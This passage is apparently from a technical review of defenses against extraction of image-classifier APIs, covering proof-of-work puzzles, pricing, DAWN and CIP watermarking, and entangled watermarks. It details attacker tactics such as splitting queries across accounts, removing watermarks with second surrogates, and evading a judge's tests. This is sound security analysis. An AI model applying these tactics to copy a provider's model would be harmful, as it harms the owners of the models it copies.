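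The figure for regular users is accurate only if it excludes the time needed to estimate leakage. In a separate timing test, labelling 64 house numbers took 0.25 seconds, or 2.17 seconds with the PATE leakage estimate. At the slower rate, 24,000 queries would take 813 seconds. This is close to the 833 seconds the researchers report without proof-of-work, so their baseline seems to include the estimate. Compared with an API that has no defense, honest querying would take about 2.5 times as long on digits, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 9 times on house numbers. A provider could reduce this delay by running the teacher models in parallel, but it would still have to train and run 50 to 250 of them.

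The steep formula also leaves little room for honest clients to differ. On CIFAR-10, the privacy cost of 9,000 unrelated photographs was only 18% higher than that of 9,000 task images, yet querying with puzzles took 131 times as long. A customer with blurry or unusual pictures could exceed the predicted privacy cost by a similar amount. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest replacing the single prediction with an upper and a lower bound if honest users vary a lot, but they don't test this.

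### What a second of computing costs

If each query requires a proof-of-work puzzle that takes one second of computing, 50,000 queries take about 14 hours on one machine. A hundred machines can do the same work in about 8 minutes because the puzzles are independent. The total computing time is the same, so an attacker who rents machines by the second pays about the same either way.

That cost is small. At a hypothetical 5 cents an hour for a processor core, 14 hours would cost about 70 cents. CopyCat's 30,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier took almost 24 hours with puzzles, which would cost about $1.20. At one dollar per thousand queries, the API fees would be $30. A puzzle would have to take 72 seconds to cost as much as the query, so even a well-calibrated one adds little to the price of a commercial API. Puzzles could matter more for a free service that cannot charge for queries.

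An honest user on a phone can't adapt to puzzles as easily as an attacker can. An attacker can run thousands of them overnight, but someone who has just photographed a plant wants its name immediately. A puzzle that takes one second on the provider's test machine might take five on a slow phone, and it also drains the battery. The wait also varies, and about one puzzle in twenty takes more than three times the average.

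The delay may be worse for users who send queries one at a time. In the experiments, puzzles added about one second per thousand honest queries on images of digits and house numbers, which suggests that each puzzle covered a batch of about 1,000. The formula sets a minimum of one second per batch, whatever its size, so a phone user who sends single pictures could wait a second for each unless the provider adjusts the formula.

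### Queries that stay cheap

The MixMatch results show that an attacker with task images doesn't need to evade the defense or make many queries. With a different leakage estimate, which treats the nearest training images as the teachers, 1,000 queries to the house-number classifier produced a surrogate with 96.8% accuracy in under 11 seconds. The main obstacle is collecting the task images, which is a serious problem for some tasks.

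Attackers without task images can look for unrelated photographs with low privacy costs. Dziedzic and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the exact privacy cost of every ImageNet photograph and sent those with the lowest privacy costs first. Against the house-number classifier, this attacker reached 88.3% accuracy with 25,000 queries in 254 seconds, slightly less time than an honest user needed. CopyCat reached 87.6% but took almost three days. On digits and CIFAR-10, choosing photographs this way cut the time by only about half.

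A real attacker wouldn't know the exact costs. When the attacker estimated them from the surrogate's uncertainty, the saving on house numbers was only 9%, and on digits the attack took longer than before. Mixing some task images into the unrelated ones lowered the privacy cost and improved the surrogate, though querying with task images alone worked better.

### New accounts and faster hardware

The puzzle's difficulty depends on a client's total, so opening a new account resets it. On digits, CopyCat's privacy cost exceeded the cost predicted for an honest user by about 272 per 1,000 queries. Under the formula, a new account that sent one batch of 1,000 queries would get a puzzle that takes about 8 seconds. Ten such accounts could complete the attack with about 77 seconds of puzzles in total, compared with almost six hours for a single account. Schwarzer and colleagues defeated PRADA the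 same way, by dividing queries among accounts.

Dziedzic and colleagues reply that each account still has to solve puzzles, and that the provider could set the difficulty from each query alone, though they leave this version for future work. It would have much weaker evidence for separating attackers from honest users, especially on CIFAR-10, where the average costs differ by only 18%.

Attackers can also get around the puzzle with specialised hardware. Bitcoin has already created a market for chips that only compute hashes, although a chip built for one hash function can't compute another. If an attacker's chip is 1,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor, a one-second puzzle takes it a millisecond. The provider can restore the one-second delay for the attacker by requiring ten more zeros, but an ordinary customer would then wait 17 minutes. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that faster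 processors have an advantage and that attackers can send puzzles to other machines.

Another proposal is proof of elapsed time, in which secure hardware certifies that a processor has waited for a set period. This saves energy and removes the advantage of fast hashing, but an attacker can still make a hundred processors wait at once.

No independent group seems to have tested calibrated proof-of-work against adaptive attackers between 2024 and 2026. *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists it among defenses that trade accuracy for security, although proof-of-work leaves the victim's labels unchanged. *ADAGE* (2025), a defense for graph neural networks, adds more noise to its answers as a client's queries become more diverse. The paper mentions extra computation as a possible substitute for the noise. *Caliber* (2026) also aims to make extraction more expensive, but by altering scores, which a label-only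 API doesn't return.

### Flat prices and volume discounts

Prices differ widely between commercial APIs. Pump's *amazon rekognition*, a guide from a company that sells cloud discounts, lists Amazon's image-analysis price as $1 per thousand images for the first million each month, $0.80 for the next 4 million and $0.60 for the 30 million after that. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists the first 1,000 images as free, then $4.50 per thousand up to 5 million and $1.80 per thousand beyond that. In Oracle's example, classifying a million images costs $250.

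| Service | 50,000 queries | 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 | $13,200 |
| Google | $221 | $49,500 |
| Oracle | $12.50 | $5,000 |

These totals assume that the attacker buys everything in one month and that Oracle's rate applies to all 20 million queries. Fifty thousand queries are enough for a typical Knockoff Nets attack, and the prices in that column would deter few attackers. The data-free attack on CIFAR-10 has a budget of 20 million queries, which is a larger expense. Amazon and Google charge less per query at high volumes, which favours the attacks that need the most queries.

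Free allowances help attackers with many accounts. Fifty Google accounts would get 50,000 free images. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021) describes an allowance of 5,000 free images a month for a customer's first year, so ten new AWS accounts would have been enough to get 50,000.

### Rising prices and rate limits

A provider could make the price rise with volume instead. If it charged $1 per thousand queries for an account's first 10,000 and $10 per thousand after that, one account would pay $410 for 50,000 queries. Splitting those queries evenly across five accounts would reduce the total to $50. An honest business that needs one account for its billing and records would pay the full $410.

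Prices could also depend on how much information a query reveals. In a blog post about their defense, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) suggest charging more for queries with a higher privacy cost, but they don't report testing this. It would have a greater effect than a hash puzzle, since the provider can set any price and faster hardware doesn't reduce it. But attackers with images typical of the model's task would still pay the lowest prices, and customers with unusual images would pay more without knowing why.

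Pricing each query separately might also help attackers. The price would show how much the teachers disagreed, and so roughly how close the input is to the decision boundary, which a label-only API normally hides. Charging one price for a large batch of queries would reveal less.

A rate limit restricts how many queries an account can send in a given period. At 1,000 queries a day, sending 50,000 takes 50 days with one account or one day with 50 accounts. The limit would slow an attacker who can't easily open more accounts, but it wouldn't stop the MixMatch attack on house numbers, which needed only 1,000 queries. Dziedzic and colleagues found that the number of queries alone is a poor basis for a defense, because Knockoff Nets can produce a surrogate about as accurate as one trained on the same number of honest queries.

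### Is a stolen label cheaper than a human one?

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that researchers often exaggerate the economic case for extraction. A model's cost includes collecting data, labelling it and training the network. An attacker still has to train the surrogate, so the possible savings are in data and labels. Stealing is worthwhile if

n_a · (p_a + c_a) < n · (p + c)

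Here n is the number of images the victim model's owner used, p is the price of labelling one image, and c is the cost of collecting one. The subscript a marks the attacker's equivalents.

Shafran and colleagues estimate that, at 2024 prices, human labels for the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 would cost about $2,000 from Google or $2,400 from Amazon. They treat collecting the images as free. A data-free attack with 20 million queries would therefore save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012. At every price in the table above, paying people to label the whole dataset would be cheaper.

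An attacker who has task images can afford to pay much more per query. Shafran and colleagues calculate that an attacker making 3,000 queries would break even at $0.80 each. This assumes the surrogate is good enough, which is doubtful with ordinary training. In their tests, 10% of the training set (5,000 images) gave a surrogate with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the victim. The calculation is more realistic with MixMatch, which reached 89.1% with 4,000 queries.

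Shafran and colleagues also found that surrogates trained on the victim's scores, the victim's labels and the true labels were almost equally accurate when the attacker had task images. They conclude that the victim acts mainly as a labelling service, and not necessarily the cheapest one. At the list prices above, though, an API label costs between 0.025 and 0.45 cents, while a human label for CIFAR-10 costs 3 to 4 cents. The saving is probably larger for tasks such as medical diagnosis, where human labels are more expensive.

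This limits how far a provider can raise its prices. Honest customers use an API partly because it is cheaper than paying people to do the same work. If the provider charged 4 cents per image, attackers would gain little from buying its labels, but many honest customers would have little reason to buy them either.

Attackers with few task images might save on data collection by using unrelated photographs. Shafran and colleagues tested how well this works when the victim gives fake labels to low-confidence inputs, much as Adaptive Misinformation does. The unrelated photographs then helped much less, and sometimes made the surrogate worse than one trained only on the attacker's few task images. Misleading labels could therefore raise the cost of extraction more than a modest price increase would.

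Attack costs may continue to fall. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) agrees that earlier work exaggerated how cost-effective extraction is, but presents an attack that reportedly needs fewer queries and less computation than previous methods. The attack trains the copied model on scores, so the savings may be smaller against a label-only API.

### When a higher price encourages copying

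A higher price can even make copying more attractive if the attacker plans to sell the surrogate. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) studies this with an economic model. The paper is about language models, but the same reasoning could apply to classifiers. An incumbent sells a model of quality q₁ at price p₁. A competitor buys outputs at that price, trains a copy of quality q₂ on them, and sells it for less. Buying more outputs improves the copy, with diminishing returns, but it never becomes as good as the original.

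Customers differ in how much they value quality. If their preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the incumbent's price isn't too high, the competitor's best price brings in

M · p₁² · q₂ / (4q₁(q₁ − q₂))

where M is the size of the market. Doubling the incumbent's price therefore quadruples the revenue from a copy of a given quality, but only doubles the cost of the outputs needed to train it. Sen and colleagues show that the competitor buys more outputs as the price rises, up to a threshold. Beyond the threshold, a cheaper and less accurate copy sells well enough, so the competitor buys fewer.

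If copying can't be detected reliably, one proposal is for the incumbent to release a cheaper model of its own. In one example, the original has quality 1 and is priced at 0.6, while the copy has quality 0.5 and is priced at 0.15. The copy wins 60% of potential customers and cuts the incumbent's share from 40% to 10%. The incumbent can take over the copy's customers by offering a model of the same quality at a slightly lower price. This is profitable if the copy's revenue, here 0.09 per potential customer, exceeds the cost of releasing the new model, here 0.01.

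None of this would deter an attacker who wants a surrogate only to craft adversarial examples, because that attacker doesn't need customers. A higher price would only make the attack more expensive, and 50,000 labels currently cost at most a few hundred dollars.

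## Can an API mark surrogates by mislabelling a few queries?

If an attacker can make enough queries to copy a model, the provider may still want to prove afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to prepare for this in *DAWN* (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks). The API returns a wrong label for a very small share of queries, fewer than one in 200 in their experiments, and the provider keeps a record of them. A surrogate trained on the answers learns these mistakes too. An independently built model is unlikely to make the same mistakes, so a suspect model that repeats them is probably a copy.

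In older schemes, owners train a watermark into their own model. DAWN instead puts the watermark in the API's answers, because the attacker trains the surrogate. DAWN doesn't prevent copying, and it can't help if the attacker keeps the surrogate private.

### How DAWN chooses the wrong labels

DAWN uses a keyed hash function, which turns an input and a secret key into 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key. For each query x:

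1. The API computes the hash of x.
2. It reads the first 128 bits as a number. If this number is below r × 2¹²⁸, where r is the share of queries the provider wants to mislabel, x gets a wrong label. Otherwise the client receives the victim's own label.
3. To choose the wrong label, the API uses the other 128 bits to shuffle the victim's highest class scores, and returns the class that now has the top score.
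4. The provider adds x and its wrong label to that client's trigger set.

Suppose r is 0.4% and a client sends a photograph of a cat. If the first half of the photograph's hash is 0.0031 of its maximum value, which is below 0.004, the API shuffles the scores for "cat", "dog" and "deer" and might return "deer". If the next photograph gives 0.52, the client receives the correct label. A shuffle sometimes leaves the top class in place, and that input can't serve as evidence because verification requires every label in the trigger set to differ from the victim's.

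The hash depends only on the input and the key, so the same image always gets the same answer, whoever sends it. Repeating a query reveals nothing, and the API doesn't need to store its answers, as it must with BDPL. Clients who send different inputs collect different trigger sets, so a match indicates whose queries trained the surrogate. This evidence is weaker if two clients send the same public photographs, because they receive the same wrong labels.

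DAWN doesn't try to identify attackers, so honest clients get wrong labels at the same rate.

### Why small changes must not alter the decision

Changing one pixel changes the whole hash. An attacker could therefore send each image with a few slightly altered copies and discard any image whose copies get a different label. To prevent this, DAWN can hash a simplified code for the image instead of its pixels. It takes 100 numbers from a middle layer of the victim and replaces each with 1 if it is above its median over the training images and 0 if it isn't. Similar images should get the same 100-bit code, and so the same treatment. An honest customer who retakes a mislabelled photograph would probably get the same wrong label.

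Szyller and colleagues tested the code on 10,000 MNIST digits, including 121 from the trigger set, making ten altered copies of each. For alterations of size 0.1 or less, 85% to 93% of the copies of trigger images kept both the victim's prediction and the watermarking decision. They conclude that the code protects the watermark.

The same test suggests a way to attack the defense. Over all 10,000 digits, more than 99.6% of copies stayed consistent, so an inconsistent answer is much more common for a trigger image. This is partly because a copy whose code changes gets a new hash, and the API rarely mislabels it. That changes the answer for a trigger image but not for an ordinary one. An attacker could discard any image with even one inconsistent copy. If inconsistencies were independent and 85% of trigger copies stayed consistent, ten copies per image would expose 80% of the trigger images,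 and the attacker would lose less than 4% of the data. In practice, inconsistencies probably cluster on a few fragile images, so the attack would expose fewer.

Szyller and colleagues left this code out of their other experiments and hashed the pixels directly.

### How strong is the evidence from a match?

To test a suspect model, the provider sends it the trigger set and counts how often its answer differs from the recorded wrong label. The test succeeds if the share of differences is below a tolerated error rate e, usually 0.5. Some matches will occur by chance. If an unrelated model with m classes matches each wrong label with probability 1/m, it passes a test on t inputs with probability

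P = Σ C(t, i) · ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ · (1/m)ᵗ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to ⌊e·t⌋

Here i is the number of differences, and C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose which i inputs differ.

For a ten-class model and a trigger set of 20 inputs, the probability of exactly ten matches by chance is 184,756 × 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or 6.4 in a million. Including 11 to 20 matches raises the total to 7.2 in a million. The table gives the probability of matching at least half of larger trigger sets, and shows the effect of doubling the rate of chance matches.

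| Trigger set | Chance match 1 in 10 | Chance match 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 50 inputs | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 109 inputs | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

The right-hand column matters because 1/m is only an assumption. An accurate unrelated model will label a clear photograph of a cat as "cat", so it will almost never match the wrong label. But for a photograph that fits no class, DAWN picks the wrong label from the classes the victim rated most likely, and another model may well rate the same classes as likely. A provider could measure the real rate by testing independently trained models on the trigger set.

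A provider who doesn't know which client to suspect has to test every client's trigger set, which multiplies the chance of a false match. With a million clients and 20 inputs each, about seven trigger sets would match an innocent model. Szyller and colleagues therefore require a false-match probability below 2⁻⁶⁴ (5 × 10⁻²⁰) after testing a million trigger sets. This takes 109 wrong labels for ten classes, 47 for 43 classes and 27 for 256 classes, or between 0.027% and 0.43% of the queries each attack needs.

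These rates are too low if an attacker needs fewer queries than the provider expects. For a CIFAR-10 victim, Szyller and colleagues assumed 100,000 queries and set r to 0.109%. The MixMatch attack, which uses task images, needed only 8,000, so the attacker would receive about nine wrong labels. An unrelated model would match at least five of those nine by chance about once in 1,100 tests. To give a MixMatch attacker 109 wrong labels, the provider would have to mislabel 1.4% of all queries. At the 0.109% rate, the attack on graph neural networks that needed 100 queries would usually receive no wrong labels.

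### Registering the evidence

A provider could cheat by finding inputs on which a competitor's model differs from its own and presenting them as an old trigger set. DAWN therefore requires the provider to register evidence in advance on a public, time-stamped bulletin board, such as a blockchain. The provider publishes one hash of the victim model and one of each client's trigger set with its labels. A hash doesn't reveal the contents, but the provider can't change them later without changing the hash.

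In a dispute, the provider confidentially gives its model and the trigger set to a judge both sides trust. The judge checks that they match the published hashes, that the provider registered the model before the trigger set, and that the model's own prediction differs from every wrong label. The judge then queries the suspect model. The suspect model's owner can contest the result by handing it over and showing that they registered it before the provider registered its model. These rules establish who registered first, but don't rule out false claims against a competitor who registered later or not at all.

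Testing one trigger set for the 256-class victim takes 27 queries and a quarter of a second, and testing 100,000 takes seven hours on one graphics processor. These figures assume the judge can query the suspect model for free. At one to two dollars per thousand queries, testing a million trigger sets of 109 inputs would cost $109,000 to $218,000. A provider who already suspects a particular client would pay about 20 cents at most to test that client's trigger set.

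### Do surrogates learn the wrong labels?

Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against two attacks. They ran the synthetic-query attack with Juuti and colleagues' methods on three small victim models that returned only labels. In the second attack, Knockoff Nets, they sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to three larger victim models that returned full scores.

| Attack | Victim's task | Surrogate's accuracy without DAWN | With DAWN | Wrong labels reproduced |
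|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic queries, labels | Digits | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Synthetic queries, labels | Traffic signs | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| Synthetic queries, labels | CIFAR-10 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Knockoff Nets, scores | Traffic signs | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Knockoff Nets, scores | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Knockoff Nets, scores | 256 kinds of object | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

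Every surrogate reproduced more than half of its wrong labels, which was enough to identify it as a copy. The figure of 100% for the Knockoff Nets surrogate on traffic signs is uncertain, because the paper's later tests start from 72.5%. Five of the six surrogates were about as accurate as they would have been without DAWN, so the watermark identified these copies without making them less useful. The sixth, on digits, lost more accuracy than 0.4% of wrong labels could directly cause, possibly because its training was unstable.

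The Knockoff Nets runs don't show what happens when that attack receives only labels, but a separate test gives some indication. In that test, large networks trained on ordinary labels, 250 of them wrong, reproduced 84% to 98% of the wrong labels by the end of training. Networks of this size have enough spare capacity to memorise isolated exceptions.

### Training that avoids memorising odd labels

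An attacker can try to train a surrogate that learns the task but not the deliberately wrong labels. Regularisation discourages a network from memorising individual examples. Two forms of it are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The attacker can also use early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out data is highest.

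Szyller and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's whole training set with all but 250 labels correct. The table shows some of the surrogates at the point in training where they classified test images best. The large networks with dropout have a different architecture from those without it.

| Task and network | Training | Accuracy | Wrong labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | Ordinary | 79% | 92% |
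| CIFAR-10, small | Dropout | 77% | 25% |
| Traffic signs, small | Ordinary | 89% | 95% |
| Traffic signs, small | Weight decay | 71% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, large | Ordinary | 90% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, large | Dropout | 88% | 97% |
| 256 kinds of object, large | Ordinary | 73% | 93% |
| 256 kinds of object, large | Dropout | 59% | 36% |

Early stopping alone did little to remove the watermark, since ordinary surrogates had already learned most of the wrong labels by the time their accuracy peaked. Regularisation failed on the large CIFAR-10 network and lowered accuracy by 14 points on the task with 256 kinds of object. On the small CIFAR-10 network, though, dropout removed most of the watermark and lowered accuracy by two points.

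Szyller and colleagues reply that the judge could raise the tolerated error rate to 0.8, so that a surrogate is still identified if it matches a fifth of the wrong labels. They consider this reliable because the trigger set has 250 inputs. By their formula, the looser test would wrongly identify an unrelated ten-class model as a surrogate about 1.7 times in a million, far above the 2⁻⁶⁴ they aim for. With the 109 inputs they recommend in practice, this would happen about once in 900 tests. A match at this level might support a case against one named client, but it would be useless for searching the records of a million clients.

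They also argue that the attacker lacks labelled test data to choose how much to regularise or when to stop training, which matters because accuracy fluctuated a lot during training. But the attacker can set aside some of the API's answers for this, since more than 99% of them are the victim model's unaltered labels. Juuti and colleagues' attacker tuned training this way with only ten images per class.

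### Discarding suspicious labels

An attacker could try to find the trigger set before training a final surrogate by looking for images that a network processes unusually. Szyller and colleagues tested an existing method for detecting poisoned training data. It trains a network on all the answers, records the activity of its last hidden layer for each image, and sorts the images of each class into two clusters. The smaller cluster should contain the mislabelled images. On average, it contained only 67 of the 250, along with 26% of the correctly labelled images, so discarding images at random would have worked about as well. This is probably because the network learns each wrong label as a separate exception, and the exceptions have nothing in common.

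Discarding labels at random is also a poor strategy for the attacker. Suppose an attacker collects 225,000 labels from a ten-class victim and uses only 100,000. The provider's trigger set contains about 245 inputs, and the surrogate matches about half of them, partly by chance. The surrogate might escape a test that requires more than half to match, but an unrelated model would match only about 25. If a judge lowered the requirement to 30%, the test would catch the surrogate, and an unrelated model would have less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of being falsely matched.

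A more promising method for the attacker is to split the answers into two halves, train a surrogate on each, and use each surrogate to check the labels in the other half. A surrogate that has never seen a trigger image is unlikely to predict its wrong label. If each surrogate agrees with the victim on 80% of images, discarding the labels it disagrees with removes a fifth of the correct labels but nearly all of the wrong ones. Szyller and colleagues don't test this method. They assume the attacker accepts every label as true.

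### Pruning and second surrogates

One way to try to remove the watermark from a surrogate is pruning, which sets some of the network's weights to zero. Szyller and colleagues tested this, among other methods, by pruning weights at random, and concluded that it removes the watermark only by ruining the surrogate. This holds for most of their results, but not for the large traffic-sign surrogate. Setting half its weights to zero lowered its accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.4%, but cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 72.5% to 33.3%. That fails the 50% test, although it is still far more than the 1 in 43 expected by chance. Standard pruning removes the smallest weights first and usually harms accuracy less, so a real attacker might do better.

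Training a second surrogate from the first works much better. The attacker labels new images with the first surrogate, which is free and adds no deliberate errors, and trains another network on those labels. Because the wrong labels are isolated exceptions, they don't enter the second network's training data unless the new images include the trigger set. The attacker can also continue training the first surrogate on the new images instead of training a new network, which the researchers call fine-tuning. Each cell in the last two columns gives accuracy, then the share of wrong labels reproduced.

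| Attack | Task | First surrogate's accuracy | Second surrogate | Fine-tuned surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic queries | Digits | 71.1% | 49.1%, 11% | 63.7%, 22% |
| Synthetic queries | Traffic signs | 50.7% | 29.5%, 3% | 42.1%, 9% |
| Synthetic queries | CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 37.8%, 3% | 38.4%, 4% |
| Knockoff Nets | Traffic signs | 97.7% | 97.3%, 18% | 97.2%, 8% |
| Knockoff Nets | CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 84.9%, 12% | 84.9%, 17% |
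| Knockoff Nets | 256 kinds of object | 72.0% | 71.0%, 10% | 70.8%, 23% |

Every surrogate fell well below the 50% needed for a match. The Knockoff Nets attacker lost 0.4 to 3.6 points of accuracy, while the synthetic-query attacker, who had few real images, lost 7 to 22. Szyller and colleagues accept that DAWN can't protect a model from someone with unlimited natural data. They expect it to remain useful for tasks such as medical imaging, where suitable images are harder to get.

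A judge who set the threshold for each case might still find evidence in some of these models. The fine-tuned surrogate that classifies 256 kinds of object apparently matched 7 of 31 wrong labels. If the chance rate were 1 in 256, that many matches would occur by chance about 3 times in 100 billion. Seven matches would be unremarkable if the rate were closer to 1 in 5 because the wrong labels come from classes that any model would find likely.

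### Splitting queries and recognising the judge

Spreading queries over several accounts doesn't remove the watermark, since DAWN gives each image the same label whichever account sends it, but it does split the wrong labels among the accounts. At a rate of 0.109%, an attacker who sends 100 photographs from each of 600 accounts receives about 65 wrong labels, and most accounts receive none. To combine these labels into one trigger set, the provider must link the accounts. Testing the suspected model on every customer's wrong labels at once wouldn't help, because chance matches would obscure the 65 it learned. Szyller and colleagues suggest raising the rate, and calculate that the provider could identify 35 colluding accounts for the 256-class victim while mislabelling less than 1% of queries. For larger groups, they rely on checks at registration, such as phone numbers and credit cards.

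An attacker who has kept the stolen training set can also try to evade the judge by looking up each incoming query and returning a different label if it appears there. The lookup takes less than 45 milliseconds. The judge can respond by adding noise to the trigger images so that they no longer match exactly. At a noise level of 0.25, all six surrogates still reproduced more than half of the wrong labels, though two exceeded half by less than two percentage points. The attacker can then search for the nearest stored image instead of an exact match, but this took up to seven seconds per query with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, which Szyller and colleagues consider too slow for a working service. They compared each query with every stored image, and an index built for approximate search would be much faster.

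### Later tests of DAWN

*DAWN* cites earlier research to argue that watermarks of this type survive fine-tuning, but its own fine-tuning test removed them. Later work supports the less favourable result. *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022) found that DAWN performed much worse overall than other watermarks, and that its watermark accuracy "drops dramatically" after fine-tuning. The paper attributes this drop to DAWN's use of trigger images from the main task's own data, because further training on the task corrects their labels. Using the task's own data is also what makes the trigger images hard to find.

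The same paper found that knowledge distillation, which trains a new network on an old one's outputs, much like training a second surrogate, removed most of the watermarks it tested. A 2021 review of watermarks for image classifiers, also titled *SoK*, reports that combined attacks removed the watermarks of every scheme it surveyed.

### Adding a watermark to misleading labels

In *Categorical Inference Poisoning*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2023) combined a watermark with a defense that tries to make the surrogate worse. They assumed a stronger attacker than most defenses do, one who has plenty of task images and queries and can change the training data after the API has labelled it. Their defense, CIP, processes each query in two steps.

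CIP begins by calculating an energy score to find out-of-distribution inputs. In its usual form, this score is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

where z_k is the victim's raw output for class k, before softmax. If the outputs for three classes are 8, 2 and 1, the energy is −8.0, which suggests a familiar input. If they are 2, 1.5 and 1, it is −2.7. CIP gives misleading answers to inputs that it considers out-of-distribution, with stronger changes for those with higher energy. An attacker who sends unrelated photographs should therefore get a poor surrogate, as with Adaptive Misinformation.

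An attacker with task images passes this check, so CIP adds a watermark to their answers. It uses a reliability score to find task inputs that are difficult for the victim, and changes their labels to plant a hidden behaviour that the provider can test for later. DAWN picks its inputs at random, but choosing difficult ones should harm honest users less, because the victim would have got some of them wrong anyway.

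Mislabelling difficult images may also weaken the evidence. Unrelated models tend to get these images wrong too, so they could match more of the wrong labels by chance, and the provider would need a larger trigger set. An attacker might also avoid the watermark by training only on images that a first surrogate classifies confidently. That doesn't work against DAWN, which chooses the images to mislabel at random, unless the attacker checks the labels themselves.

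Mei and colleagues say CIP works with an API that returns only labels, but it requires out-of-distribution data and retraining the victim model. Their tests of a plain energy detector suggest how many attack queries CIP's first step can miss. With a threshold that accepted 95% of honest queries, the detector let through 2% of clothing photographs sent to a digit classifier, 35% of CIFAR-100 photographs sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 64% of indoor scenes sent to a flower classifier. The CIFAR-10 figure rose to 58% when the honest queries came from a different photograph collection with the same classes. CIP's retraining may lower these rates.

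Zhang and colleagues report that CIP performed well against Knockoff Nets, data-free extraction and attackers with plenty of task images, and that it did better than DAWN. They summarise these results without separating label-only APIs from those that return scores. Any comparison of surrogate accuracy favours CIP, since DAWN doesn't try to lower it. A harder test of CIP's watermark would be to train a second surrogate on the first one's labels and check whether it still shows the hidden behaviour.

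## Can a watermark trained into the victim survive extraction and removal?

DAWN marks surrogates through wrong labels in the API's answers, and honest customers receive some of those labels too. A provider can avoid this by training the mark into the victim model. The victim learns to give a secretly chosen label to a small set of unusual trigger inputs, such as digits with a white square in one corner, and to classify everything else normally. Honest customers almost never send such inputs, so they lose accuracy only if the extra training makes the victim worse at its task. As with DAWN, the provider tests a suspect model on the trigger set, and the watermark success rate is the share of those inputs that receive the chosen label.

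Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, call this black-box watermarking because the test needs only the suspect model's outputs. Other schemes hide a message in the network's weights. A surrogate has its own weights, so extraction does not copy that message.

### Why extraction loses an ordinary watermark

The attacker doesn't know the triggers and has no reason to send them. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the consequence with a tiny victim model. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns class 1 if they add up to more than 1. The owner also wants it to return class 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that no ordinary input has. The victim computes

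R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and returns class 1 if the result is above 0. R leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. For ordinary inputs, the formula simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct for the task. When x₂ is −1, the result is x₁, which is positive, so the watermark works.

An attacker who queries only ordinary inputs gets the surrogate 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1. This surrogate is almost right on the task, but its output is at most −0.04 when x₂ is −1, so it returns class 0 there and does not reproduce the watermark. Similarly, Jia and colleagues found that in a small network trained on MNIST, digits with a white square activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them.

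Hard labels should make the watermark even less likely to survive extraction. If an attacker sends task images to a victim with 98% accuracy, the API returns the true label for 98% of them. A competitor could get the same labels by paying people to label the images, so these answers can hardly identify this particular victim. Scores reveal more because a watermark can shift the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes even when the top class is right.

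### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues' design, Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), trains the victim to recognise triggers with the same internal features that it uses for ordinary images. A surrogate that learns those features for the task may then learn the watermark as well. The provider embeds it in three steps:

1. It chooses a source class and an unrelated target class, for example images of "1" and the label "9".
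2. It adds a small pattern to the source images, at the position where the pattern most affects the entanglement, and labels them "9".
3. It trains the victim on ordinary batches, and every so often on a batch that mixes triggers with genuine nines.

For the mixed batches, the loss is

L_CE − κ · Σ_l SNNL_l

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy and κ sets the strength of the entanglement. SNNL_l, the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer l, measures how far apart the triggers and the genuine nines are in that layer:

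SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j in i's group} e^(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} e^(−‖xᵢ − x_k‖²/T) ]

Here xᵢ is the layer's output for image i, the sum over j excludes i, and T controls how quickly an image's weight falls with distance. The fraction is roughly the share of an image's near neighbours that belong to its own group. If the groups form separate clusters, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and the loss about 0.69. The minus sign in front of κ means that training favours mixing.

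Jia and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's architecture and unlabeled training images. The table compares EWE with an ordinary watermark. Each success rate is the measured rate minus the rate for an unmarked model.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy, ordinary mark → EWE | Ordinary mark in surrogate | EWE mark in surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.0% → 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
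| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 90.5% → 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 91.6% → 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken commands | 98.1% → 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% → 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% → 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

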